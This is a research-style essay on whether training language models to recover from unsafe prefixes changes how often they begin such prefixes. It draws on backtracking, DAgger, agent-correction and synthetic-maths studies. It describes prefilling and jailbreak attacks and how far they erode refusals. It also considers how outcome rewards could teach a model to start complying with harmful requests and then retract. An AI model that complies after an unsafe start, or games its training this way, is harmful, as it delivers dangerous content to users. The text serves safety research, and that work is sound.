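# Does training language models to recover from unsafe prefixes change how often they enter them?

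## What recovery training is, and the rates it could change

Recovery training is a family of methods in which a developer gives a language model the start of an unsafe answer, a faulty line of reasoning or a wrong course of action, and trains it to correct course from there. The idea predates its use in language models. DAgger, a method from imitation learning, trains agents on corrections of their own mistakes. Conventional safety training instead teaches the model to refuse harmful requests at once, but this tends to fail in some cases. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, assume that models will probably always produce some unsafe text, and suggest that a model may spot harm more easily once it has written part of it.

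Evaluations of these methods usually measure how often the final answer is unsafe, not how often the model starts with an unsafe prefix. A model that has learned to recover might produce unsafe prefixes less often or just as often. It might also produce them more often, because an error it can correct later carries little penalty.

### Why a bad opening tends to continue

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the request and everything it has written so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. The model learned mostly by predicting how existing text continues, and text that begins like a set of instructions usually turns out to be one, so the model tends to continue a response the way it began.

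Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how strongly the opening of an answer affects the rest. They collected harmful answers to 330 harmful requests from a jailbroken version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo (one with its safeguards broken), then had Meta's chat model Llama-2-7B-Chat continue from the first few tokens of each answer. Without these tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave almost no harmful answers. It gave them in 42.1% of cases after five tokens and in 57.0% after forty. Opening with a refusal had the opposite effect. The base version of the model, which has no safety training, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when its answer began with "I apologize, but I cannot".

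Prefilling means writing the first part of a model's output for it. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it to software developers as a way to control the format of an answer. It can also be used as an attack, and it is the standard way to test in the lab what a model does after an unsafe start. Some companies have since stopped supporting it. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped support in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still prefill its output, and the attack can still work on newer models. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that prefilling 25 harmful tokens cut refusals from about 100% to below 10%, including in OpenAI's gpt-oss.

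Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows part of the mechanism. Researchers tricked Claude 3.5 Haiku into spelling out the word "bomb" and beginning to give instructions. They found that features promoting grammar and consistency pushed the model to finish its sentence before refusing in the next one, even though it had already detected that it should refuse.

Ordinary mistakes similarly lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong answers in the history. The more wrong answers the history held, the worse the models did on later turns, and this was true of larger models too. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, so it is not inevitable, but results from adding numbers may not carry over to refusing dangerous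 requests.

### How developers train recovery

Three kinds of training come up repeatedly. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given answers by raising the probability of each token in them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and training reinforces whatever the high-scoring attempts contain. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on the final result, not on the steps leading to it.

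A typical SFT example for recovery consists of a harmful request, the opening of a harmful answer, and a refusal that interrupts it. SFT trains the model to produce every token included in the loss, so unless the developer excludes the harmful opening, it also teaches the model to write that opening.

The remedy is loss masking. The loss is the number that training pushes down, and in SFT it adds up how improbable the model finds each token of the example. Masking leaves chosen tokens out of the sum, so that the model reads them but gets no training to produce them. If x is the request, h the harmful opening and s the safe continuation, the masked loss is

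−log P(s | x, h)

whereas the unmasked loss would be −log P(h | x) − log P(s | x, h). The extra term is the one that teaches the error. Zhang, Chi and colleagues leave it out for exactly this reason.

DPO can have the same effect without a mask. Zhang and colleagues use one kind of pair for backtracking in which both answers begin with the same unsafe opening. The preferred answer then discards the opening with a special reset token and starts over, while the rejected answer continues from it. DPO compares the probabilities of the two answers, and the opening cancels because it contributes equally to both.

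### Entry, recovery and violation

An unsafe prefix is the opening part of an answer, reasoning trace or action sequence that already breaks the safety rules or is heading there. Three rates describe what becomes of such prefixes:

- The entry rate, e, is the share of runs in which the model produces an unsafe prefix itself, with nothing planted.
- The recovery rate, r, is the share of runs with an unsafe prefix that still end safely.
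- The final violation rate, V, is the share of runs whose delivered result is unsafe.

If every violation passes through an unsafe prefix, then

V = e(1 − r).

The assumption fails if a clean-looking reasoning trace leads to a harmful answer, or if an agent does damage through a series of steps that each look harmless. If a share u of the runs without an unsafe prefix end badly, the formula needs a further term, (1 − e)u. The rate r refers to the model's own unsafe prefixes, while a prefilling test measures recovery from prefixes that somebody else wrote, which may be easier or harder to recover from.

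Qi and colleagues similarly write the probability of a harmful answer as the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. In their extreme case, the first factor is 0 and the second is 1, so the model looks perfectly safe until somebody supplies the first token. In the terms used here, e and r are both zero.

Some invented numbers show why V alone is a poor guide.

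| | e | r | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| After training, familiar inputs | 20% | 90% | 2% |
| After training, unfamiliar inputs | 20% | 50% | 10% |

Out of 1,000 runs, the original model starts badly in 100 and recovers in 20 of those, which leaves 80 violations. The trained model starts badly in 200 and recovers in 180, which leaves 20. This fourfold drop in violations would look like a clear success in a paper that reports only V, even though bad starts have doubled. If recovery then drops to 50% on inputs unlike the training data, the trained model has 100 violations, more than the original model's 80. At 200 bad starts, it must recover in 60% of them just to match the original.

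Had the entry rate stayed at 10%, the same drop in recovery would have given a V of 5%, still better than the original 8%. (The comparison is somewhat generous to the original model, whose own rates would probably get worse on unfamiliar inputs too.)

### Would entry fall, stay the same or rise?

The argument that recovery training lowers the rate of unsafe openings depends on generalisation. To turn back from the middle of a harmful answer, a model needs some internal representation of the text as harmful, and the weights that hold it also produce the first token. If training sharpens this recognition, the model could well use it earlier than the training examples require, at the start of the answer or even when reading the request. *Self-ReSET* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a model's own unsafe reasoning. On one adversarial prompt, the base model planned the harmful text from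 the first token, while the trained model reasoned about the request and refused, with no unsafe reasoning. This single pair of transcripts shows that the effect can happen, but not how often.

Much recovery data also contains examples that teach plain prevention. Half of the safety examples that Qi and colleagues drew had no harmful opening, just a request and a refusal. Zhang, Chi and colleagues likewise add a standard loss term for giving the safe answer straight away. If entry falls after this sort of training, the ordinary refusals may be the cause, and testing this would require a comparison model trained on those alone.

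Results from agents are hard to interpret for a different reason. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, trained an agent that operates a desktop computer to continue from failed runs and repair them. Afterwards, the agent also did better on tasks begun from a clean start. On one benchmark, the share it completed in at least one of three tries rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. That gain could come from making fewer mistakes or from repairing the same number more often.

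The argument for no change is simpler. If the loss leaves out the prefix, nothing in the training directly encourages or discourages writing it. Masking of this kind is common well beyond safety:

- *Reflective Recovery* (2026) uses it for reasoning problems and computes the loss only on the new continuation.
- *SWE-Lego* (2026) keeps a coding agent's faulty steps in the context but does not train on them, and reports a gain of more than two points.
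- *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) trains a model to notice that it has drifted off topic, with a loss that begins at the phrase where the model corrects itself.

*RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), on agents for satellite imagery, says only that the erroneous action contributes no *direct* supervised loss. Masking that action removes one cause of a rise in the entry rate, but the rate could still change indirectly, because an update that changes what the model writes after the prefix also changes the weights that produce the prefix.

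*PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives prevention and recovery separate terms in the training objective. The paper examines failed runs of a text-based household game that contained a decisive early mistake. Replacing the mistake with the right action raised success in replays from 8% to 59%. Leaving the mistake in and dictating the next two actions raised it to 58%, so final success alone hardly distinguishes prevention from recovery.

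Recovery training could teach a model to imitate unsafe prefixes, and so enter them more often, if the mask is missing or covers the wrong tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, sensibly recommends training agents on the tokens they chose and masking whatever their tools returned. But a model also chose the tokens in its own mistakes, so this rule leaves them unmasked. If the model makes a mistake, recovers and succeeds, an outcome reward gives credit to the whole attempt, and training can then strengthen the mistake along with the repair.

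The entry rate could also rise because training stops penalizing errors that the model recovers from. Suppose a safe result earns a reward of 1 and an unsafe one earns 0. If e is the entry rate and r is the recovery rate, the expected reward is 1 − e(1 − r). Lowering the entry rate by one percentage point then raises the expected reward by 0.008 when the recovery rate is 20%, but by only 0.001 when it is 90%. The pressure to avoid errors therefore weakens as the model gets better at recovering, and disappears if it always recovers.

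This alone would only let the entry rate drift. The rate would rise only if something also favored the unsafe opening, such as a helpfulness reward that the model can get by starting to comply. A licensed error is one that becomes more frequent because training has made later correction reliable or rewarding. Recovery is robust if it works on errors the model makes without a planted prefix and does not come with a higher entry rate.

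The three predictions mostly describe different training set-ups, so they conflict less than they seem to. A masked SFT run and a reinforcement-learning run with an outcome reward could easily move e in opposite directions.

### When a bad start matters even if the model recovers

When a model drafts something unsafe in private, notices, deletes it and sends a good answer, often nobody is harmed. In some settings, though, an unsafe start does damage that a later correction cannot undo.

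The clearest case is an agent that acts on the world, since some actions can't be undone. The decisive mistakes in He et al. include those that make a task unsolvable, after which no recovery skill helps. Other errors are reversible in principle but get written into files and databases before anyone checks. Among the failures that Hu et al. annotated, 78.1% of errors surfaced three or more steps after the step that caused them, with a median delay of 17 steps. Agents that took over such runs detected the inherited error at most 44.0% of the time. Being good at the task helped little. The model Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of the tasks on one benchmark from scratch but detected at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs.

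Text can be irreversible too, because chat services commonly stream an answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that can stop an answer midway, but by then the user may have read the first half. A reset token helps only if the service holds the text back until the model has finished. *SafeRI* (2026), a method for models that read both images and text, is designed to avoid this problem by starting the correction just before the first clearly risky token. Its intervention is "causal but not retroactive", so it doesn't remove anything the model wrote before the correction.

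Recovery may fail under conditions that the training did not cover. After backtracking training, the Gemma-2-2B model of Zhang, Chi and colleagues reset itself in 92.7% of runs with a planted opening, but in only 23.5% under AutoDAN, an attack that uses long manipulative prompts unlike anything in the training data. The model still had plenty to recover from, since 60% of those attacks succeeded, though part of the drop could reflect fewer unsafe responses. Llama-3-8B's reset rate fell less, from 98.9% to 84.5%. Recovery may also fail after a long harmful opening. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that models trained to refuse partway through an answer did so only about 40% of the time once the opening reached 500 tokens.

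## DAgger: training agents on corrections of their own mistakes

An agent that learns by copying an expert sees only the situations the expert gets into. A good driver rarely drifts off the road, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of getting back onto it. The learner will still make mistakes, and each one can put it in a situation the recordings do not cover, where it is likely to make more. This mismatch between the situations in training and those in use is called covariate shift.

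### How fast mistakes compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Take a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Call the expert's policy π\* and the learner's π, and write J for the expected total cost of a run. If the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the states the expert visits, then

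J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε.

The square appears because the learner has T chances to make a first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. (ε is an error rate per step, unlike the entry rate e, which counts whole runs.)

Mistakes do accumulate this quickly in some tasks. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time, using the previous item as input. Suppose the model errs 1% of the time when that input is correct. Over 100 items, it would make one mistake on average if it were always given the correct previous item, but about 29 if it had to use its own predictions.

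### The algorithm and its guarantee

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, changes where the training examples come from:

1. Collect runs by the expert and train a first policy to imitate them.
2. Let the current policy attempt the task, and record every state it visits, including those it reaches through its own mistakes.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of these states. The expert's answer becomes the label, whatever the learner did there.
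4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best on validation runs.

In step 2, the expert can also take some of the actions itself, each with probability β. This stops poor early policies from filling the data with states that a better policy would never reach. The theory requires the average β to shrink toward zero over the iterations, so that the learner eventually takes nearly all the actions.

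After a number of iterations roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε + O(1),

where O(1) is a term that doesn't grow with T. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on the states that the learners visited during training, and u is the recoverability constant. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks do not have, so for language models the bound is more of a guide than a guarantee.

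Suppose the learner takes one wrong action and the expert then finishes the task. The extra cost, compared with the expert acting throughout, is at most u. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and total error grows only linearly with T. If one mistake can make every later step fail, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the extra cost is at most 10 under the quadratic bound, but about 0.3 (plus the constant term) if u is 3.

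u depends on the task and the expert, not on the learner. Training can teach an agent to recover as well as the expert does, but the agent won't learn to restore a deleted database if the expert can't. When mistakes are irreversible, training can only reduce ε.

A policy with error rate ε on its *own* states makes Tε mistakes per run on average, so the share of runs with at least one mistake cannot exceed Tε. If the labels come from a safe expert, and every unsafe prefix starts with a departure from those labels, then the entry rate e is also at most Tε. Reducing ε across the states the model visits therefore lowers the upper limit on the entry rate.

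### Relabelling the point of error

*Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) states that DAgger's main advantage is teaching the learner to recover from past mistakes, a common description that is true but omits half of what the algorithm does.

Suppose an agent in a household game has to heat an egg but picks up a tomato. DAgger adds a label for the state before the mistake (take the egg) and one for the state after it (put the tomato down). The first label directly lowers the entry rate, because making the agent more likely to take the egg lowers the total probability of all other actions. The second label trains recovery. A dataset that begins with the tomato in hand lacks the first label, so training on it can change the entry rate only through generalisation.

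Whether recovery training changes how often a model enters unsafe prefixes depends largely on whether it corrects the decision that went wrong. Two methods can both train on the model's own mistakes, and the papers describing them can both cite DAgger, even though only one method corrects that decision.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, mostly omit that correction. A student model starts to fix a software bug, and a stronger model takes over at a random turn without being told that another model made the earlier moves. They keep only runs whose final patch passes the tests, and exclude the student's turns from the loss. In one such run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the expert found and fixed it. Training on this run shows the student how to continue after 29 wasted turns, but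 not what it should have done in any of them. Because the switch is random, it sometimes comes before anything has gone wrong, and the expert's turns then show the student how to act before a mistake as well.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the method beat training on complete expert runs by a relative 14% for a 7B model and 13% for a 32B model. Lauffer and colleagues point out that the method lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee. But it lets them check whether the expert's continuation solves the task, whereas in DAgger the expert labels one step at a time and may never see the result of its advice.

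They also found that some runs that passed every test contained long loops of nearly identical actions, such as repeatedly reading a file in chunks. Training on these runs severely degraded performance, which they attribute to the model learning the loops. Filtering by outcome does not remove such runs, so they also drop any run with three identical actions in a row or at least 20 consecutive file reads.

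### DAgger for software agents

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stay closer to the original algorithm in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. Their students are Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher is a 30-billion-parameter coding model. At each turn, the environment executes either the teacher's action or the student's, chosen by a weighted random draw. In both cases, the teacher labels the state with the action it would take, and the student trains on that label. So when the student opens the wrong file, the data contain both the action it should have taken and how to recover from the mistake.

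A variant, which they call AggreVaTe-style after a related algorithm, lets the student act alone for up to about 40 turns before the teacher finishes the run. It resembles the method of Lauffer and colleagues, except that the teacher also labels the student's turns.

They compared both with three alternatives:

- SFT on 684 successful teacher runs.
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task, here with an outcome reward.
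- On-policy distillation (OPD), in which the student produces the whole run and training adjusts its own tokens according to how probable the teacher finds them.

The figures are the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, out of the 466 that ran in their set-up.

| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| OPD | 23.4% | 26.2% |
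| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The GRPO comparison is weak because GRPO trained on only 293 tasks, while the other methods used 2,338. The gains over SFT and OPD are more informative.

These students spent little time in situations created by a long series of their own errors. The teacher's share of turns started at 100% and fell to 60%, where it stayed. At that level, the student has about a 1% chance of controlling any given five turns in a row. The training runs therefore consisted largely of good work with scattered student mistakes. This departs from the theory, which requires the teacher's share to go to zero.

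Li and colleagues say their method improves recovery, among other behaviours, but they don't count the errors the agents made or repaired. Their closest proxy for ε is the divergence between the student's and the teacher's token probabilities on states from the student's own runs. Under SFT, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. Under DAgger-style training, it stayed near 0.10. This suggests that the student departs less from the teacher in these states than it does under SFT, but the average combines turns before a mistake with turns after one.

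The paper's failure analysis used Claude Opus 4.7 to assign a main cause to each unsolved task. Among failed runs that submitted a patch, syntax or runtime errors were the main cause in 15.9% after DAgger-style training and 20.3% after SFT. The agent both made these errors and left them in place, so the drop could reflect better prevention or better repair. The paper also highlights repetitive loops, which account for 44.3% of non-submissions under OPD and 22.7% under DAgger-style training. But there were only about seven non-submissions under OPD and ten under DAgger-style training, far too few to support much.

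A fairly small experiment, which Li and colleagues did not run, would separate the two effects. It would use the AggreVaTe-style runs to train one student with the teacher's labels on the student's own turns and another without them, then count how often each makes mistakes in new runs.

### Prevention and recovery as separate terms

PivotOPD, by He and colleagues, makes such a comparison easier because it has separate terms for prevention and recovery. It defines a pivotal mistake as an action that increases the minimum number of turns needed to finish the task, or makes the task impossible. ALFWorld, the household game used in the paper, comes with a program that can compute this minimum exactly. Most environments have no such program, so during training a larger model reads each finished run, picks out turns where the agent may have gone wrong, and names a better "gold" action for each.

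For prevention, a frozen copy of the student receives the gold action as a hint and rescores what the student wrote at that turn. Training then moves the student toward the hinted copy's scores. For recovery, the mistake stays in place and the larger model supplies a good next action. The hinted copy writes a response that leads to this action, and the student learns to produce that response without the hint.

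Teaching recovery requires this extra text because the student rarely recovers unaided. If training only reweights the student's own attempts, it reinforces each action in proportion to the probability that the student tries it. Even a very good action is barely reinforced if that probability is near zero.

The ablation on ALFWorld with a 1.7-billion-parameter student gave these success rates, in percent:

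| Training | Cleaning tasks | Heating tasks | Two-object tasks | Average of six task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery only | 66.7 | 40.9 | 76.2 | 64.7 |
| Prevention only | 93.2 | 70.2 | 43.4 | 72.5 |
| Both | 93.7 | 72.6 | 58.5 | 73.7 |

On average, prevention alone does nearly as well as the full method, and recovery alone does clearly worse. The comparison somewhat favours prevention, because He and colleagues raised its weight a hundredfold when they used it alone. Recovery matters much more in some settings. On two-object tasks it easily beats prevention, and in an online shopping environment adding recovery training raised the best validation score by 21.5 points.

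He and colleagues then tested recovery itself, with an 8-billion-parameter student. They took 72 pivotal mistakes from failed runs of the untrained model and restarted each model eight times from just after each mistake. The untrained model recovered in 8.3% of restarts, a model trained with standard OPD in 20.3%, the prevention-only model in 45.8% and the full method in 72.7%.

A model with no dedicated recovery training recovered 45.8% of the time, more than five times as often as before, so learning to avoid mistakes seems to have helped it recover from them too. Some of the improvement may come from the ordinary reinforcement learning that accompanies both losses, since there is no replay figure for that alone. Recovery training would lower the entry rate only if learning to recover also helped the model avoid mistakes. Testing that would require a count of the pivotal mistakes that the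 recovery-only model makes in fresh runs, which He and colleagues do not give.

They do report that, over 120 training steps of standard OPD, the share of tasks the model failed dropped from 79% to 56%, while the share it failed after a pivotal mistake dropped only from 51% to 49%. The second figure measures unrepaired mistakes, so it is closer to e(1 − r) than to e. It leaves out runs in which the agent made a pivotal mistake but still succeeded. The ALFWorld program could label those runs too, so the entry rate could have been measured.

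The OPD result also shows that suppressing one particular mistake does not necessarily prevent others. Training cut the median probability of the original wrong action from 0.999 to below 0.00001, but the probability of the right action stayed below 1% at every pivotal turn, so nearly all of the probability went to other actions. The model failed about seven in ten of the same tasks again, and in about half of the 72 it repeated the same kind of mistake. DAgger's labels avoid this problem because they raise the probability of the right action rather than only lowering that of a wrong one.

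On software tasks, He and colleagues used only the prevention loss, applied to the agent's final action. The share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved rose by 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 points with standard OPD. Good results from PivotOPD are therefore not always evidence for recovery training.

### Planting the wrong action

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, build recovery examples from an expert's runs, without running the student through whole tasks. At a random step in a run, they insert a wrong tool call and an unhelpful result from the tool. They then add a sentence saying that the previous call failed and a different approach is needed, followed by the expert's original action. The student trains on the correction and sees the wrong call only as context. Researchers have planted errors in mathematical solutions in a similar way.

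This kind of planted error is artificial in two ways. It is a random choice from the available tools, so it may look nothing like the mistakes the student tends to make. The tool's reply also makes the failure obvious, whereas an agent that has picked up the wrong object or edited the wrong file often gets no error message.

The main loss in Agentic-DPO is much closer to relabelling. At each step of an expert's run, the student proposes four actions. Chen and Yuille keep the most probable one that differs from the expert's choice, and use DPO to make the expert's action more likely relative to it. This trains the student against a mistake it was likely to make, at the step where it would make it. But the training covers only states that the expert reached, so it lacks DAgger's coverage of the states the student reaches on its own.

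Their ablation comes closer than the other agent studies to isolating how recovery examples affect entry. On the tool-use benchmark StableToolBench, they score a single action by whether it matches the correct one. The model acts from a clean start and has no later chance to repair a mistake, so one minus the accuracy is the rate of wrong actions. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model had an accuracy of 90.9% when trained with the planted errors and 89.2% when trained without them. For a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the accuracy was 76.5% with them and 76.1% without.

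These differences are within the variation between training runs, so there is no sign that the planted errors made wrong actions more common, and no solid evidence that they made them rarer. The recovery examples helped more on altered versions of the tasks, which had changes such as renamed tools or irrelevant extra tools. Accuracy there was 85.5% with the recovery examples and 78.5% without them for Qwen, and 72.8% with and 65.3% without for Gemma. But training with and without the recovery examples both included the DPO loss against the student's own mistakes, which could have hidden a harmful effect of the examples.

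### From task errors to unsafe behaviour

All these agents were making task errors, such as opening the wrong file or calling the wrong tool, and none of the studies measured safety violations. The point about labels carries over most directly. In a chat, the state before an unsafe opening is the user's request, so the equivalent of DAgger's relabelling is ordinary refusal training on requests that the current model answers badly. This takes few resources, and the same dataset can also include recovery examples.

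Long reasoning traces are harder to correct because someone has to find the point where the reasoning turned unsafe. The larger models in He et al. flagged a turn within one step of the first true pivotal mistake in 77.8% of failed household runs, but the game had clear rules and the models could see how each run ended. *Self-ReSET* replays the model's own unsafe prefixes, which gives the model realistic states to recover from but does not by itself correct the decision that led to them.

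The incentives also differ. An agent gains nothing by picking up the tomato and loses turns. ALFWorld runs stop after 30 turns, so even an outcome reward somewhat discourages mistakes that the agent could repair. A chat model, however, can earn a helpfulness reward by starting to comply with a harmful request, and it loses almost nothing by retracting a sentence. Licensed error could therefore appear in safety training even if it never appeared in household games or bug fixing.

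DAgger's guarantee covers the states a policy reaches on tasks like those it trained on. It offers little assurance against deliberate attacks, which use requests unlike those in training or insert a prefix the model would not have written itself.

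## Mathematics: does error-and-correction data teach the errors?

Mathematics allows a cleaner test than agent tasks do, because a program can write the problems, plant known kinds of errors and check every step of a solution. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, used such problems to test whether a model trained on many errors, each followed by a correction, learns to make the errors itself. Unlike most studies of recovery training, theirs counts how often the trained models had to correct themselves.

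### Planting errors in school mathematics

The problems come from iGSM, a synthetic dataset of school word problems. Each problem describes how some quantities depend on others (a school's film studio might have five more backpacks than its dance studio) and asks for one of them. The solver has to calculate the quantities in an order where each step uses only numbers it already has. All calculations use integers modulo 23, which keeps the arithmetic easy, so most of the difficulty is in finding the order.

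Each step of a solution names one quantity and then computes it. The most common mistake is to name a quantity before computing everything it depends on. An ordinary model can't erase the name, so the solution goes wrong at that point.

Ye and colleagues added this same mistake to correct solutions. At the start of each step, with probability p, they inserted the name of a quantity that the solver could not compute yet, followed by a [BACK] token that cancels it. After each error, they inserted another with the same probability, so several errors could come before one correct step. They called p the retry rate and tried values from 0.01 to 0.5.

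The experiments used small models trained from scratch, with 12 layers and an architecture close to GPT-2. Each model was trained on the same number of tokens. Errors make solutions longer, so models trained on data with a higher retry rate saw fewer problems. For most retry rates, one version was trained with the errors included in the loss and another with the errors masked.

The medium problems had at most 15 operations in training and up to 23 in testing. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right. These are the accuracies on the 23-operation problems, in percent, for two versions of the dataset that differ in whether the question comes after the description or before it:

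| Retry rate | Question last, errors in loss | Question last, errors masked | Question first, errors in loss | Question first, errors masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | – | 78.3 | – |
| 0.05 | 83.9 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 90.9 |
| 0.5 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 94.5 | 93.2 |

Accuracy rose from about 78% to 94–95% at best, and masking the errors from the loss made no consistent difference. Across all the medium and hard tests, accuracy averaged 91.8% when the training data contained no errors. At a retry rate of 0.5, it averaged 97.5% with the errors included in the loss and 97.7% with them masked.

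### How many errors the models made

Suppose a model simply copied the habits of its training data. Before each correct step, it would write a first error with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on. The expected number of errors per step is then

p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p).

The models corrected themselves much less often than this:

| Retry rate | Copying, per step | Copying, over ten steps | Observed per problem, errors in loss |
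|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.5 | under 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 2 to 4 |

Ten steps is, if anything, low for the harder problems, since an example in the paper with only seven operations takes six. Ye and colleagues conclude that retry data teaches models to correct errors "rather than encouraging mistakes".

That is fair if the alternative is faithful copying. But to see whether the training raised the entry rate, we have to compare the model with one trained on error-free solutions. The entry rate here is the share of solutions that contain at least one error, corrected or not. The error-free training data contains no corrections, so almost any error the model trained on it makes should cause the solution to fail. Its entry rate on the hardest medium problems is therefore about the same as its failure rate, 22%.

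For the models trained on retry data, the count of [BACK] tokens doesn't give the entry rate directly, because it misses errors that the model never corrects and the averages cover only correct solutions, which tend to have fewer errors. But the averages do allow a rough bound. At a retry rate of 0.2, with the errors in the loss and the question last, 8.4% of solutions fail. The other 91.6% contain fewer than 0.3 retries on average, so at most 30% of them contain any. The entry rate is then between 8% and 36%, which could be well below or well above the error-free model's 22%.

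At a retry rate of 0.5, the entry rate almost certainly rose. If errors were roughly independent, an average of two per solution means that about 86% of correct solutions contained at least one. Only 6.4% of solutions failed, which implies that the model recovered more than nine times in ten. It therefore made errors in perhaps four times as many solutions as the model trained on error-free data, but still got far more problems right.

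Most of this is probably not licensed error. Masking the errors reduced the number of retries at this rate without reducing accuracy. If the model had made more errors because it could reliably correct them, masking should have had little effect, since the masked model corrects at least as well. Imitation explains the difference better. But Ye and colleagues don't report that masking eliminates the retries, so a smaller licensing effect remains possible.

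### Why low-temperature decoding hides errors

Ye and colleagues explain the low counts by noting that a correct step is still the most likely choice. At a retry rate of 0.2, the data continue with a correct step 80% of the time. Even at 0.5, a correct step can be the most likely one if the errors are spread over many different wrong steps. In their example, there are two correct quantities to name next and eight wrong ones, so each correct name has a probability of 25% and each wrong name 6.25%.

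Whether a model makes the likelier choice depends on the temperature, which controls how closely its choice of each token follows its probabilities. At temperature 1, the model picks a token with a probability of 20% about 20% of the time. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) the model always picks the top one. Ye and colleagues tested their models with greedy decoding and with beam search, both of which suppress scattered errors. Beam search keeps several candidate solutions and prefers the more probable ones.

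Sampling at temperature 1 should bring many of the errors back. A model that had perfectly learned the data with a retry rate of 0.2 would make at least one error in 89% of ten-step solutions (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Ye and colleagues give no retry counts for plain sampling at this temperature, but an earlier paper in the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), describes a similar experiment with artificial grammars. Models were trained on strings of symbols, some of which contained grammatical errors. When the models generated new strings at temperature 1, the share with errors was close to the share in the training data.

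At low temperatures, models from the same study could continue a damaged string correctly in about 60% to 82% of cases, depending on the type of damage, even if every string in their training data had contained errors. A model trained on clean strings managed only about 30%. Exposure to errors therefore made the models more robust, but they had also learned to produce the errors. (The strings contained no corrections, so this is evidence about imitation only.)

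The explanation based on scattered errors also applies poorly to unsafe openings, because these are often stock phrases. For example, 40% of the answers to harmful requests in a safety dataset might begin with "Sure, here is" and then turn back, while the other 60% refuse at once, split equally among six wordings that each start with a different word. If the developer includes the openings in the loss and the model learns these proportions, it will begin with "Sure" every time under greedy decoding, but only 40% of the time when sampled at temperature 1. Low temperature suppresses errors in iGSM, but here it would raise the entry rate.

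Refusals are often formulaic too, and if they all began with the same word, greedy decoding would always refuse. The outcome depends on how the data distribute probability over the first few tokens, which developers can check before training. Shared first words may also explain why greedy decoding doesn't remove all the errors in iGSM at a retry rate of 0.5. The names of quantities are several tokens long, and when wrong names share a first word, their probabilities add up on that word.

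### Fine-tuning and pretraining

Before training models on retry data, Ye and colleagues tested whether they could detect mistakes from the internal states of models trained only on correct solutions. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads those states, to predict whether a given quantity was ready to compute. The probe was right 99% of the time overall, and it flagged about 60% of the quantities the model had just named by mistake.

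Detecting errors helped only a little on its own. Making the model go back and sample again after each detected error raised accuracy on the hardest medium problems from 78% to about 80%. Even a perfect detector, with up to ten retries per solution, raised accuracy to only about 85%. Training on retry data worked much better, so it must have changed more than the model's ability to notice errors.

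Next, they tried to add the skill later, by fine-tuning an error-free model on retry data. They used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank sets the size of that addition. Ye and colleagues give these average accuracies over all medium and hard tests, in percent, at a retry rate of 0.2:

| Training on retry data | Errors in loss | Errors masked |
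|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | 85.2 | 90.5 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 90.5 | 92.3 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 91.8 | 92.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Pretraining from scratch | 96.2 | 96.3 |

The model pretrained on error-free data scored 91.8% before fine-tuning, so LoRA barely helped at best. A shortage of data doesn't explain this, because on the medium problems LoRA used as many tokens as pretraining had. Full fine-tuning worked, but it took as much training as pretraining had.

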